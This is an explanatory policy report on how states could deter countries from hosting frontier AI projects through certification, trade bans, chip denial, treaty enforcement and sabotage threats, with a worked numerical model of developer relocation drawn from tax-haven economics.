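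### Trade bans on uncertified countries

The mildest proposal would treat weak AI rules much as governments treat weak aviation safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted common standards for frontier AI and could reliably enforce them. The country's own regulators would inspect the companies. The idea came from the international bodies for aviation and shipping and from the Financial Action Task Force.

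In one version of the standards, a certified country would have to license large models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations. A data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips could lose its licence if it rented computing power to an unlicensed developer. A country that let its data centres serve unlicensed developers, even foreign ones, would risk losing its certificate.

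Certified states would penalise an uncertified country as a whole. They would ban imports of any goods made with the help of its AI, and they could refuse to export chips to it. In principle, the import ban would affect a developer in a haven that used an unreleased model to design drugs, a case the EU's AI Act hardly covers. In practice, customs officers cannot tell by inspecting a drug which model designed it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect governments would need new kinds of trade controls.

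International penalties often fail because each state would rather let another bear the cost of imposing them. The researchers propose making enforcement of the trade bans a condition of certification. If France stopped enforcing the bans, it would lose its own certificate and its free access to the other members' markets. Governments could then avoid enforcement only by acting together. But if a large market left, others might follow, and the bans might become voluntary or the agreement might collapse.

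Small countries could join cheaply, because the organisation would inspect companies for governments that lacked the staff. In a summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start the scheme and draw in the rest through trade. Whether this would work depends on which states start it. If the United States stayed out, the members would have to ban goods made with the help of leading American models, which few governments would be willing to do.

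The proposal also does not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for its military or intelligence services. A government determined to keep a foreign developer could therefore put the developer's project under its defence ministry.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a working precedent for using trade to penalise countries outside an agreement. Its members agreed to cut and later phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty's trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each member to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in January 1990. The original version, also published by UNEP, barred developing-country members from exporting the chemicals to non-members starting in 1993 and provided for a later ban on imports of products containing them.

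According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the protocol's trade limits were meant to stop producers from moving their factories to countries that had not signed. But Duncan Brack, who studied the protocol's effect on trade, found that negotiators later disagreed about the limits' main purpose. Some thought it was to get as many countries as possible to join, while others thought it was to stop industry from migrating, with wider membership as a side effect.

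Members could exempt a country that had not joined the treaty from the trade limits if it submitted data showing that it was meeting the treaty's targets. An AI agreement could offer the same exemption to a state that is willing to follow the rules but cannot easily become a member, as might be true of Taiwan.

Membership grew from 46 countries at the start to every country by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. It is harder to say how many joined because of the trade limits. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992, and accounts of the treaty often cite its fear of losing its markets. But China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the members had agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. The WTO's *International export regulations and controls* describes the cost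 to poorer countries as a major concern in the negotiations. The import ban and the fund arrived in the same year, so the dates of joining don't show how much effect each had. They suggest that a threat to trade works better when combined with help for countries that comply.

The protocol also had two advantages that an AI agreement might lack. First, its original members included all the major producers of the chemicals, so a country outside had few alternative suppliers. An AI agreement would need both the United States and China as members to have the same advantage. Second, many of the products made with the chemicals still contained them. The treaty required its members to consider also banning products that no longer did, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs, but in 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Most goods designed with the help of AI would present the same problem,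 because they contain no AI.

### Denying chips to host states

States that supply chips could put pressure on a host without tracing any goods. Under the scheme that Trager and colleagues propose, members could refuse to sell advanced chips to any uncertified country. The researchers point to existing export control groups, whose members agree not to make a sale that another member has refused. Without such an agreement, a host refused by one supplier would try the next.

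In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter version as a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under their draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to any country outside the treaty. They would also need permission to sell such a country any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. That includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a country that stayed out could also find it harder to buy everyday electronics.

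The draft would still let outsiders rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could monitor their use. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step. Such a ban would have a similar aim to the November 2026 American rule, but that rule penalises the data centre first and targets customers from particular countries. The draft would penalise a whole country for staying outside the treaty, even if that country had no dangerous project.

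Chip denial is most useful before a project starts, because a host that already has a data centre full of chips can finish a training run without another delivery. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a haven cut off from new ones would gradually lose its capacity, but that may be too slow to stop a project that needs only months. Denial would also do little to a host that could make its own chips or buy them from a country outside the agreement. China's growing chip industry is therefore a serious obstacle to any agreement that China does not join.

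Hospitals, universities and companies in the host country would lose access to new chips too. Their complaints might push the government to close the project, or instead to buy chips from a supplier that imposed no conditions.

### The MIRI draft treaty and countries outside it

Scher and colleagues want to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks, until researchers can make it safe. They think this could take decades. They propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the level at which Trager and colleagues would start requiring licences. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to monitoring.

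The draft pays close attention to havens because, it argues, a partial pause would soon fail. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the rules elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and nobody knows how long either developer would then need to build superintelligence.

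Members would be responsible for private projects on their territory. The draft also covers projects split among countries. If a company in one state hired someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each state would have to stop the part within its jurisdiction. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by spreading itself over several member states, as the holding company in Nussbaum's example did.

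Members could act against a project in any country, including one that had never signed, if they had credible evidence that it was violating the treaty's limits in pursuit of superintelligence. They would not have to prove the developer's intent, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised work beyond its limits has this aim. Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centre. They would have to limit harm to civilians, state publicly what would end the action, and stop once the threat was gone.

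A country could not escape these penalties by leaving the treaty. It would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment. Even after it left, other members could attack a dangerous project there.

Treaty members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack under the treaty as aggression. A country outside the treaty and its allies would not have made that promise, and that country could regard the destruction of a data centre as an act of war. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to self-defence against an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that a training run abroad is a comparable threat.

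A small host would also have little protection against misuse of the treaty. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each attack but could take formal decisions only by consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own attack had been unjustified.

Scher and colleagues admit that there is currently no political will for the treaty. They cite earlier action against weapons programmes to show that governments have used such measures, not that the measures always work. Measures against Iran included sanctions, the Stuxnet cyberattack reported in 2010, and Israeli and American air strikes in June 2025. The clearest warning is North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. A government that wanted a frontier project badly enough might accept similar penalties.

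### Sabotage between major powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence without a treaty. It argues that a state which tried to dominate others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could hack it, damage its power supply or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

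The authors answer the objection that they are calling for attacks by saying that they are describing a situation that may soon exist "between major powers". They argue that states already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's projects, and that such threats, if carefully managed, could prevent conflict, as they think nuclear threats did in the Cold War.

Deterrence works differently when the project belongs to a private company in a third country. Suppose the United States and China both pause, an American developer moves its work to a data centre in a small Gulf state, and China threatens to disable the data centre. The Gulf state has no frontier project in China to threaten in return, so deterrence is no longer mutual. China might therefore find the threat easier to carry out, but it would also have less reason to be careful.

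The host state might give in more easily than a major power would. It may want the data centre for income and prestige and have no ambition to dominate anyone, so a modest threat could outweigh the benefit. It can also stop the work by cutting off the electricity. But the American owners might ask the American government for help, and an attack on the data centre could then become a confrontation between China and the United States, even though that government had opposed the project. The developer could also try to start again in another country, which would be harder for a government running its own project.

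*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over an arms race, because mutual threats slow both sides down. But it warns that the threats in MAIM could lead to war, and that sabotage might hold back the most advanced systems for a while but probably would not stop AI development permanently. Better protection could also make the situation more dangerous, because if developers learned to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat a rival had left.

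Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's comparison with nuclear deterrence partly answers the worry about war, since they argue that the risk of escalation makes each side cautious. This is less reassuring for a third country, because the nuclear powers avoided attacking each other directly in the Cold War but fought or supported many wars on other countries' territory. The critics' argument about delay is stronger when the project is private, because a company whose data centre is destroyed may still have its model weights stored elsewhere.

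### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Drones hit two directly in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone landing nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

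The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power to the machines. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Two of the three "availability zones" in AWS's Emirati region went offline. Each zone is a group of data centres meant to keep working if another group fails. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attack disrupted about 60 AWS services. Customers had trouble with banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

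Iran was retaliating in a war, not trying to slow the development of AI. The day before, American and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the drones that damaged the data centres were part of a barrage against several Gulf states, as Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* explains. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but did not disclose whether the attack affected its work.

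The attack is poor evidence on whether threats make a host close a data centre, because the Emirates and Bahrain could not have ended the conflict by shutting down Amazon's sites. It is better evidence of how exposed a host can be. Iran said it struck the Bahrain site because of how the American military used it, but the damage was on Bahrain's territory, and the customers in the region who lost services included people with no part in the war. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, emphasises that data centres have physical locations that drones can find.

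A frontier training cluster could be even more vulnerable than an ordinary cloud region, because a training run needs thousands of chips working together, while a bank can move its software to another AWS region. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Stronger walls, underground halls, jamming and air defences would help, but they are expensive and might not stop repeated waves of cheap drones.

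The effect of the strikes on later investment is less clear. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage, so an operator in the Gulf would have to buy separate cover or bear the risk itself. Brookings, writing five months after the attack, gives no figures for insurance costs and names no project that moved because of the strikes. It expects the location of data centres to become a security decision as well as a commercial one.

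### Finding a project and its backers

Countries that want to penalise a host first have to know what is happening there. Certification is the least demanding way to find out, because inspectors mainly examine a country's laws and how well it enforces them, and do not have to find a particular project. But a government could pass good laws and quietly not enforce them against one favoured developer, and inspectors might not notice before the training run was over.

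Sabotage requires information about individual sites, as does chip denial unless suppliers cut off every country outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the training limit in their draft, so 1,000 would take less than two weeks. A developer could therefore break the limit at a site that intelligence services might miss. Frontier projects use far more computation, which makes them easier to find.

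From the outside, a data centre that is training a forbidden model can look much like one that is answering customers' questions. The draft treaty would put inspectors and monitoring equipment inside the building, but a country outside the treaty could refuse to admit them. Other governments would then have to rely on spies, whistleblowers and records of chip sales. They might accept weak evidence for a trade restriction, which they can reverse, but a mistaken air strike on an ordinary data centre could kill people and start a war.

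They may also have to work out who is behind the project. The Chinese developer that rented chips in Malaysia did so through a local company, and a frontier project could use several layers of such companies. This matters little for certification, which holds the host responsible for what it allows, but much more for sabotage. If China believed that the American government was secretly supporting the developer in the Gulf, it might threaten Washington as well as the host. If China was wrong, Washington could not meet its demand, because it would not be running the programme.

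An attacker that hides its identity when sabotaging a data centre lowers its risk of retaliation, but a host that mistakes the sabotage for a technical fault will not change its policy. To influence the host, the attacker has to make clear what it objects to, even if it never publicly admits responsibility.

### Whether a host would believe the threat

A threat to cut off chips is fairly credible because a few countries control the supply and the United States already restricts exports to many others. A threat to ban trade is credible against a small host whose goods are easy to replace, but would be much less so against the United States, as the dispute over the global minimum tax showed. Making enforcement a condition of membership would help, but it cannot force governments to keep an agreement that has become too burdensome.

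The threat of force is most credible against a weak host without a powerful protector. Iran's strikes showed that a government will attack commercial data centres in wartime, but attacking them in peacetime, to prevent a danger that many governments do not accept is real, would be a much larger step. Attacking a nuclear power would risk nuclear retaliation. The hosts that most wanted a project for military purposes could therefore be the hardest to threaten.

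A host must also believe that complying will leave it better off. Under the certification scheme, a country could regain access to trade by improving its rules, and the MIRI draft would require attackers to say in advance when they would stop. Ending the penalties may not undo all the damage, however. Countries that left the financial grey list recovered only part of the foreign capital they had lost. If a host expected investors to stay away even after it closed a project, it would have less reason to close it.

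## A model of where frontier projects would settle if hosts were penalised

A government threatened with a penalty for hosting a project has to weigh that penalty against what it would gain from hosting, and a developer that badly wants to leave home can offer it more. A simple model shows how these amounts affect one another for one developer, its home state and the states it could move to.

### What a site is worth and when a host accepts

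Each site gives the developer access to compute, staff and capital. To find what the site is worth, the developer subtracts two costs from the value of that access. One is the cost of the restraint it would face there, such as lost months or work it could not do. The other is the cost of moving, which is zero at home. If a stands for access, r for restraint and m for moving, a site's worth v is

v = a − r − m

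The developer goes to the open site with the highest worth. It can pay the host to accept it, for example through taxes, shares or free computing for the government. It will pay at most the difference between this site's worth and that of the next best open site, because if the host asked for more, the developer would do better at the other site.

The host also has its own benefit from the project, b, such as jobs, prestige and early use of the technology. Against these gains it sets the expected penalty, which is the probability p that other states punish it multiplied by the damage d they would do. If v′ is the worth of the developer's next best open site, the host accepts when

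b + (v − v′) > p × d

An expected penalty of 16 could mean that the host has an 80% chance of losing 20 to a trade ban, or a 10% chance of losing 160 to an air strike. Treating the two as equal is a simplification, because a government might fear the strike more. If other states might punish the host even after it refused a project, the penalty includes only the extra risk from accepting.

### An illustrative example

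The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale, and nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer.

| Site | Access | Restraint | Moving | Worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Small rich state | 90 | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Rival great power | 85 | 5 | 30 | 50 |

The small state's own benefit is 8. The rival has nuclear weapons and makes its own chips, so no penalty other states are willing to impose would deter it. Neither state pays the developer to come.

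Without penalties, the project moves to the small state, which is worth 5 more to the developer than home. If other states threaten the small state with an expected penalty of 16, the developer can offer it at most 5 to host the project. That would bring the small state's total gain to 13, which is less than the penalty, so it refuses. Deterring the host state then works, because the developer still values home more than the rival and stays there.

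Next, the home state raises its restraint to 60, perhaps by replacing a licence with a pause. Home is now worth only 40 to the developer, so the rival, at 50, becomes its second choice. The developer can therefore pay the small state up to 25. Adding the small state's own benefit brings the total to 33, so an expected penalty of 16 is no longer enough to deter it. If other states raise the penalty to 36, the small state refuses again, but this time the developer moves to the rival.

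The same calculation for other levels of restraint gives the following results.

| Restraint at home | Worth of home | Most the developer can pay the small state | Penalty the small state would accept | Where the project goes if the small state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | Nothing, since it prefers home | – | Home |
| 30 | 70 | 5 | Up to 13 | Home |
| 40 | 60 | 15 | Up to 23 | Home |
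| 50 | 50 | 25 | Up to 33 | Home or the rival |
| 60 | 40 | 25 | Up to 33 | The rival |

Stricter restraint at home therefore raises the penalty needed to close the small state. The increase stops at a restraint of 50, because beyond that point the developer compares the small state with the rival instead of with staying home. Without the rival, the developer could pay the small state up to 35 at a restraint of 60, and only a penalty above 43 would close it. The rival, which nobody can deter, makes the small state easier to close, but closing it is less useful because the developer can move to the rival.

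### How the result compares with a model of tax havens

The link between restraint and the penalty needed does not depend on these particular numbers. Konrad and Stolper (2016), in *Coordination and the fight against tax havens*, found a similar link in a more elaborate model. In that model, many investors first decide whether to hide money in a haven. The haven then decides whether to keep their secrets or give in to international pressure. If it gives in, the investors' home countries learn of the money and punish them.

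In that model, the haven keeps its secrecy as long as the fixed cost of outside pressure is no more than

(s − c)(t − s) / (τ − s)

Here s is the haven's fee, t is the tax at home, τ is what an investor loses if the haven gives in, and c is the part of the pressure that grows with the amount of money hidden. Suppose investors have $100 in total, the fee is $5, the tax is $25, an exposed investor loses $45, and c is zero. The haven can then withstand pressure that costs it up to $2.50. If the tax and the loss from exposure each rise by $10, the limit rises to $3.

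These limits are lower than the $5 the haven would earn if everyone invested. At a cost of $4, both the haven and its investors would gain if everyone used it, but the haven closes anyway. Each investor worries that others will stay away, which would leave the haven with too little revenue to hold out.

A frontier developer is a single large customer, so it has less of this problem. But it still needs lenders, chip suppliers and staff, who would be reluctant to commit to a host they expected to give in to pressure. The small state might therefore be easier to close as a haven than the table suggests, especially before the developer has built anything there.

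Konrad and Stolper also found that a haven with very low fees cannot hold out for long, because it has too little revenue to lose. A developer might therefore pay its host more than the minimum, to give the host a stronger reason to protect it. They further found that lenient treatment of tax evaders who come forward makes havens more resistant, since investors then risk less by using them. A home state that promised an amnesty to returning developers might likewise make leaving less risky, although the amnesty could also bring some of them back.

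### Why the last haven costs the most to close

The example has only one small state, but a developer would probably have several to choose from. *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) studies what happens when a high-tax country tries to close two havens that compete for its residents' money. Some of the money never leaves home, some will go only to a particular haven (because of its language or location, for example), and the rest goes to whichever haven charges the lowest fee. The high-tax country can pay a haven to shut down.

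Suppose residents own $100 billion and the tax at home is 30%. They move $20 billion to whichever of two havens is cheaper and keep the rest at home. The havens undercut each other until their fees fall to zero, so both would agree to close for almost nothing if they had to close together. But if one closes first, the other can charge as much as the tax. It then earns $6 billion and will want that much to close.

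Elsayyad and Konrad therefore recommend a joint offer, which pays both havens or neither, so that neither can hope to be the last one left. They find that if the high-tax country has to close them one at a time, it should start with the haven that has the most loyal customers. They also warn that early successes are a poor guide to how hard the remaining havens will be to close. In their model, closing only one haven always leaves the high-tax country worse off, because the other then charges that country's residents a monopoly price.

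Adding a second small state to the example raises the cost in the same way. Suppose this state is worth 73 to the developer, its own benefit is also 8, and restraint at home is 60. While both small states are open, the developer would pay the first no more than 2, so the first would refuse if it expected a penalty above 10. The developer would then turn to the second state and could pay it up to 23, the difference in value to the developer between that state and the rival. Closing the second state would take a penalty above 31.

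The first state could then change its mind, because the developer would again be willing to pay it up to 25. To keep both states closed, the others would have to threaten each with a penalty large enough to close it even if it were the only one left. This problem doesn't arise in Elsayyad and Konrad's model, because a haven that takes the payment stays closed. They chose payments over punishments mainly to keep the analysis simple, but the choice affects their advice. If a joint payment depends on every host refusing, a host that accepts the project loses the payment. A joint threat offers no reward for refusing, and the last host still gains from accepting if the penalty is too small. The advice to start with the strongest haven may not apply either, because savings can be divided between havens and a single training cluster cannot.

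Economists disagree about whether closing only some tax havens is worthwhile. *Tax competition with parasitic tax havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2009) presents a model in which it still helps non-haven countries, partly because they can then raise taxes that competition had kept too low. In this model, closing a few of the larger havens even benefits the havens that remain. Elsayyad and Konrad reply that the model does not specifically consider competition between havens.

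The objection about monopoly prices is weaker for AI. A high-tax country minds when its residents pay large fees abroad, but states that want to stop a frontier project may welcome the last remaining host charging the developer heavily. They would worry more about which state that host is.

New hosts could also appear. *The Market for Tax Havens* (Laffitte, 2024) traced when 48 havens created their offshore laws and found that rising demand for offshore services helps explain why countries become havens. Becoming a haven also raised their GDP per person. If the same is true of AI, stricter restraint in the main developer countries would raise the penalty needed for each host and make more countries want to become hosts. New hosts would appear more slowly than new tax havens, because building a power supply takes much longer than copying a law.

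### Projects in states too strong to punish

When restraint at home exceeds 50 in the example, pressure on small states drives the project to the one state that nobody can deter. Similarly, sanctioned tankers moved to the Russian registry, and deposits moved from havens that had signed treaties to havens that had not. With several developers and several small hosts, the same pressure could concentrate otherwise scattered projects in one or two great powers.

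The states applying the pressure would gain something, because the developer is 25 worse off with the rival than in the small state. The difference arises mainly because moving to the rival sets the developer back more, and in practice much of that setback would be delay. But those states would lose most of their influence over the project, which they could have threatened again while it was in the small state. The home state might also prefer almost any other host for strategic reasons, since its rival could use the results for military purposes.

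Other states could ask the small state to impose safety conditions on the project instead of refusing to host it. If the small state raised its restraint from 5 to 25, it would still be worth 55 to the developer, more than the rival or a home state with a restraint of 60. The project would stay there under five times the rival's restraint. Using the threat of penalties to secure safety conditions might therefore achieve more than using it to secure refusal, provided that outsiders could check whether the host enforced the conditions.

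The home state could also keep the project by reducing its restraint to just under 50, as long as other states kept the small hosts closed. Or it could raise the cost of moving through exit control, such as a ban on exporting chips. If exit control added 20 to the cost of moving anywhere, moving to the rival would be worth only 30, and the home state could impose a restraint of up to 70 without losing the project to the rival. Unlike host-state deterrence, exit control works against the rival as well as the small state.

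A rival that wanted the project could make the problem worse by paying the developer to come. If it offered 15, the most restraint the home state could impose without losing the project would fall from 50 to 35. European politicians have already discussed offering Anthropic capital and a legal base, so such an offer is plausible. But if a company had worked with its home government's armed forces, its staff might resist a move far more strongly if the invitation came from a military rival.

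### Four ways the rules could develop

So far the model has held each state's restraint fixed, apart from deliberate changes, but in practice governments respond to one another. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold extended their game from one government and one company to many of each, and described four possible global outcomes.

One possible outcome is a set of separate local regimes, in which countries regulate differently and tolerate some evasion while companies continue to work across borders. This can last if compliance is cheap. In the example, the developer has no reason to leave home while restraint there is below 25.

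Another outcome is harmonisation, in which countries agree on common rules or recognise each other's. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of competition authorities, which aligned their merger reviews more closely because one country's veto could ruin an international deal. If all three states in the model imposed a restraint of 60, home would be worth 40 to the developer, the small state 20 and the rival −5. The developer would have no reason to move, however strict the common rules were. But if the rival stayed out of the agreement, it would still be worth 50 and win the project.

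A single large market can also set the standard for everyone, as when Apple adopted USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. Such a rule adds the same cost for a developer serving that market wherever it is based, so the developer cannot avoid it by relocating.

In the last outcome, fragmentation, each country insists on its own regime, and companies have to build separate products or give up some markets. A developer that moved abroad could then lose its customers at home. If that loss came to 20, the small state would be worth 55 and the rival 30, the same as under the exit control described above. Fragmentation may therefore keep developers where they are. It would also encourage more governments to support a national project, and host-state deterrence would have little effect on projects that had never moved.

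In 2025 Lancieri and colleagues expected countries to insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data but to cooperate where both sides gain. Lancieri's journal article describes a trade-off in which tolerating differences invites regulatory arbitrage, while suppressing arbitrage risks fragmentation. It predicts that countries with similar interests will form clubs. The American chip rule of November 2026 fits the forecast about computing infrastructure. However, a club would leave the most important gap in the example open if the rival great power stayed outside it.

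### Hidden projects, patrons and state takeovers

The example assumes that other states know where the project is. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper from MIRI on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists several ways this assumption could fail. Smuggled chips leave few records. Some states may refuse inspection, and researchers may move to countries where other governments struggle to monitor them. He thinks governments could manage a few such states through diplomacy, economic pressure or threats of force, but that enough untracked chips would make monitoring unworkable.

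In the model, concealment lowers the probability of a penalty. Suppose a weak state imposes no restraint and offers the developer access worth 55. Moving there costs 10, so the option is worth 45. When restraint at home is 60, this is 5 better than staying home but worse than moving to the rival, so the developer would choose the weak state only if the rival will not take it. The developer can then pay the weak state up to 5. The state also gains 8 from hosting, so it would accept an expected penalty of up to 13. If the penalty if discovered is 60 and the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected penalty is only 12, and the state accepts the developer.

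Weak states are less attractive than this suggests, because the host might seize the chips. But a weak government might be unable to close a project, in which case threatening the government would not work and other states would have to act against the project itself.

A host with a powerful protector might also take the risk. If the protector's support halved the chance of punishment, an expected penalty of 36 would fall to 18, and the small state in the example would accept the project. But the protector could also use its influence over the host to close the project. Barnett thinks an agreement between the United States and China could work partly because each could bring in its allies. He warns that this would become harder if more states stopped siding clearly with either of them. A protector's effect on restraint therefore depends mainly on whether it has joined the agreement.

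The rival great power could seize the project once it arrived. If the developer saw a 40% chance of this and put no value on a project it no longer controlled, the value of moving to the rival would fall from 50 to 18 (60% of the 80 left after restraint, minus the full moving cost of 30). The developer would then prefer to stay at home under a restraint of 60. Fear of seizure could therefore do more to keep the developer in a strict home state than a threat against small hosts would.

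The rival could instead hire some of the company's researchers and start its own project. Barnett notes that states may be as unwilling to open classified research programmes to inspectors as they are to open military data centres. He adds that few people can advance the frontier, so others might notice if a government recruited them for a secret programme. The model leaves out the risk of a new project because it covers only the movement of an existing developer.

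Leaders may also decide not to carry out their threats. Barnett acknowledges this, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. If so, stricter restraint at home would raise the penalty needed to deter hosts, but would also make the threat more credible. That credibility would help against small hosts but much less against a nuclear power, because fear of AI does not make attacking one less dangerous.

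### Smaller and distributed training runs

Deterring host states is most useful when few states can host a frontier project and other states can find it easily. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years at the slowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the fastest. Projects this small would have many more possible hosts and would cost less to move.

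Large data centres would still have an advantage, because a developer with more chips can use the same methods to build a better AI system. A project that needed only a few thousand chips would therefore fall behind the frontier unless a general pause had stopped the largest developers.

Developers may also learn to spread one large training run over many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects that a state could do this at a tolerable extra cost, for example by using 20 data centres of 5,000 H100s each instead of one with 100,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption that frontier training happens in large, identifiable data centres "increasingly fragile", though it accepts that nobody knows whether dispersed training can keep up with the frontier.

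If the sites were in 20 countries, a developer that lost one to a threat would lose only a twentieth of its chips, and it could look for a replacement while the other sites kept working. Each host would also have a smaller project to lose, so a smaller penalty might persuade it to close its site. But the states applying pressure would have to find and threaten many hosts at once. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of clusters that escape monitoring, or asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that dispersed training produces. He concedes that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

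Pressure would also have to work before training ended. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. A host that gave in afterwards would still stop the developer from building its next model there, but it could not take back copies of the finished one.

### When the home state is the haven

The example begins with a strict home state and permissive alternatives. At the end of 2026, the leading American developers are closer to the opposite situation. The main federal instrument is a voluntary accord, and the United States also has most of the computing capacity.

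If restraint at home reduced the project's value by only 5, home would be worth 95 to the developer, compared with 75 for the small state and 50 for the rival. The project would then stay at home even if other states closed every small host, so to stop it they would have to deter the home state itself. The developer could offer its home government up to 20 to resist, the difference between home and the small state, on top of whatever that government already gained from the project. If the home state were the United States, it could also retaliate against most of the countries that tried to deter it.

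Developers elsewhere might then treat the United States as their haven. Lancieri and colleagues said that President Trump's order of January 2025, which rescinded several of the previous administration's AI safety measures, might invite companies to move there for looser rules. Suppose a developer in a stricter country has access worth 70 and faces a restraint of 20, so staying is worth 50. If moving to the United States cost 15 and gave it access worth 100 with a restraint of 5, the move would be worth 80, and a threat against small hosts would not affect the developer's choice.

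The countries losing such a developer could use their own exit controls, or make access to their markets depend on how it trained its models. A European rule that cost the developer 10 wherever it trained would reduce its gain from ignoring safety without giving it a reason to leave the United States.

The sequence in the example would become relevant if Washington imposed a strict restraint and meant to enforce it. Small hosts would then matter, and so would whether China imposed a similar restraint. Until then, threats against countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would mainly affect Chinese developers that rent chips there and American companies that build abroad because they lack enough electricity at home.
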